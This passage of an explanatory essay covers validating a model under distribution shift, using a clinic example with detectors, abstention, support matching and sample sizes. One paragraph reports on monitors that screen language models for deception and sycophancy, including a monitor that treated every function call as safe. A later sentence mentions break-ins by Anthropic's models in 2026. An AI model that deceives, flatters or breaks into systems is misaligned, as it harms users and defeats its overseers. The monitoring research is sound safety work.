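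The estimate is wrong if new patients inside a box have a different error rate from the old ones. Each box also limits at most ten of the representation's features, and two of the three network designs had 4,096 features, so a patient who differs from everyone in the archive on the remaining features still counts as familiar.

### What unfamiliarity detectors measure

Many researchers have tried to flag unfamiliar inputs one at a time, usually with a network trained only on familiar data. One common score is the distance from an input's representation $\phi(x)$ to the nearest class average $\mu_c$, adjusted for the spread $\Sigma$ of the training data:

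$$\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Another is the network's uncertainty, $1-\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and the other score measures whether the network is unsure which familiar label to give it, so neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network learns only the features it needs for its task. Their network, trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats. The distance score ranked a random dog picture as less familiar than a random picture from the three trained classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

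A model's uncertainty does not reliably show whether a picture is unfamiliar. Models give high uncertainty to familiar ImageNet pictures that contain several objects, and low uncertainty to many unfamiliar pictures. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models did better, but even a very large one trained on internet pictures represented some unfamiliar pictures so similarly to familiar ones that a simple classifier could not separate them. Training a network to give high uncertainty to a collection of unusual pictures improved detection of unfamiliar ones on most tests, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by over 10%.

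By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input comes from the new source are proportional to the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. A detector built from training data alone has no information about $q$. The clinic has some in its current patients' records, and it could train a classifier to tell those from the archive's. Li and colleagues trained a similar classifier as a benchmark, using both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and it outperformed the standard detectors. Their criticism is therefore strongest when the developer has no data from actual use.

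Even a perfect detector of new kinds of input would not show the clinic which predictions are wrong, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on a familiar one. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026) make this point about software that detects people in pictures, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. The distinction also matters in Li and colleagues' language example, where a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave no useful warning on a second collection of sentence pairs. The task was of the same kind, so many of the unflagged answers may have been right.

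Unfamiliarity detectors can still be useful alongside other checks. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies classifiers that screen language models' behaviour for seven kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. One classifier had learned from its training data to treat every function call as safe. Adding an unfamiliarity detector to a small classifier worked better than using a classifier 20 times larger. The test cases differed from the classifiers' safety training data but not from their pretraining data, so the result may not extend to completely new situations.

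### Letting the model abstain

A developer can have the model pass a case to a person instead of answering when the input looks risky. Zimmermann and Holzbach compare a person-detector's internal features with those of a general vision model and reject pictures on which the two diverge. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the pictures and 84.5% of those in the accepted pictures, where it still missed about one person in six.

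If the clinic's records state the patient's group, the clinic can send everyone in group C to a doctor, and the model's accuracy on the remaining patients is 95%. Otherwise the clinic needs a detector. Suppose the detector flags 80% of group C and 5% of everyone else, and the flagged patients in groups A and B are typical of their groups. Doctors then see 12.5% of all patients. Group C makes up 2.3% of those left to the model, whose accuracy on them is between 92.8% and 95.1%. If the detector flags only 5% of group C, as it would if those patients looked like group A, the range is as wide as before. The clinic can't tell what share of group C the detector flags unless it knows which patients belong to that group.

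### Matching the labelled data to the unlabelled data

Unlabelled records can also help train a better model. *Support matching*, which Kehrenberg and colleagues tested on coloured digits, compares small sets of examples, or "bags". A clustering program first sorts the unlabelled pictures so that each bag can contain every combination of digit and colour in about equal numbers. The main network then learns to represent labelled and unlabelled bags alike while keeping the information about the digit. If purple 4s occur only in the unlabelled data, the network can make the bags match by representing a purple 4 like a green 4, which means ignoring colour.

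When purple 4s were the only missing combination, the method with clustering was roughly 95% accurate or better even on the colour with the lower accuracy. The comparison methods did no better than guessing on purple digits. The method also matched or beat the comparison methods at recognising smiles in photographs of faces when one combination of smile and sex was missing, although the clustering identified the missing combination with only about 60% accuracy.

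Group C is more like a second experiment, in which the labelled data had no purple digits at all. The typical result was still good, but some of the 30 runs failed badly. There are two ways to pair the digits:

| Labelled digit | Correct pairing | Wrong pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Green 2 | Purple 2 | Purple 4 |
| Green 4 | Purple 4 | Purple 2 |

The correct pairing and the wrong one make the labelled and unlabelled data match equally well. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that only the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions favours the correct pairing, and that nothing in the data guarantees it. In the clinic example, the wrong pairing would mean mistaking group C's healthy patients for sick ones and its sick patients for healthy ones.

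Users of the method must also know in advance how many combinations exist. For data about people, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest getting this number from a recent census.

### Asking people who know

The clinic could similarly compare its archive with a census or disease registry. If group C makes up 10% of the district and none of the archive, the gap is obvious. This works only for traits that the census records. Weighting by education and race was also not enough to correct the Census Bureau's vaccination survey.

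For other traits, developers need people who know the subject. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 others in the industry. Many teams tried to imagine what could go wrong and tested for that, while others waited for customers to complain. Of those surveyed, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed.

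The groups that matter depend on the task. One interviewee said that people usually think of sex and ethnicity, but that for software that marks essays, the important distinction might be between native and non-native speakers. A team may also know too little about a group to fix a problem it has found. One team's software misidentified celebrities from some countries, but the team could not easily add pictures of them because none of its members knew what they looked like.

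Holstein and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, so the percentages don't describe the whole industry. They suspect their interviewees were unusually motivated to deal with unfairness, in which case other teams may overlook more. The study dates from 2019, but more recently, a gap in testing came to light only after the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026.

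### Building in a known law

Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the missing data. In the epidemic example, two very different forecasts fit the early case counts because those counts could not show how long people stay infectious. Doctors can measure that period by following a few patients, and this measurement is enough to choose between the forecasts without data from the peak.

This works because the equations of the epidemic are known and only one number is missing. Conventional weather programs have a similar advantage with record-breaking storms. No comparable equation gives the risk of disease in group C, so a doctor's belief that the disease affects everyone alike still has to be tested on patients from that group.

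### How many patients are enough

Suppose the clinic arranges definitive tests for a random sample of its group C patients and compares the results with the model's predictions. If the model's accuracy on the group is $a$ and the sample has $n$ patients, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. To get a margin of $m$, the clinic needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 246$ patients. If the clinic doesn't know what accuracy to expect, it should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 385.

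The next table assumes that the model is right for 80% of the sample and that its accuracy on groups A and B is exactly 95%.

| Group C patients tested | Accuracy on group C | Accuracy on all the clinic's patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 85.5% to 95.5% |
| 25 | 64% to 96% | 91.9% to 95.1% |
| 62 | 70% to 90% | 92.5% to 94.5% |
| 246 | 75% to 85% | 93.0% to 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 93.3% to 93.7% |

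The first 25 patients remove about two thirds of the uncertainty about overall accuracy, although the formula is rough for so small a sample. If the clinic tested patients at random from all three groups instead of selecting them from group C directly, it would need about 2,460 tests to include 246 from group C.

These margins are valid only if the sample is representative. If the clinic tests only the group C patients who look ill, the estimate will be wrong and the margin will not include that error, as happened in the large vaccination surveys.

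The clinic may need to know what share of sick patients the model detects more than it needs the overall accuracy. If 10% of group C has the disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate but detects none of the sick patients. A sample of 246 people would include about 25 who are sick, so if the model detected 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 16 percentage points. To reduce it to five points, the clinic would need 246 sick patients, which would mean testing about 2,460 people from group C.
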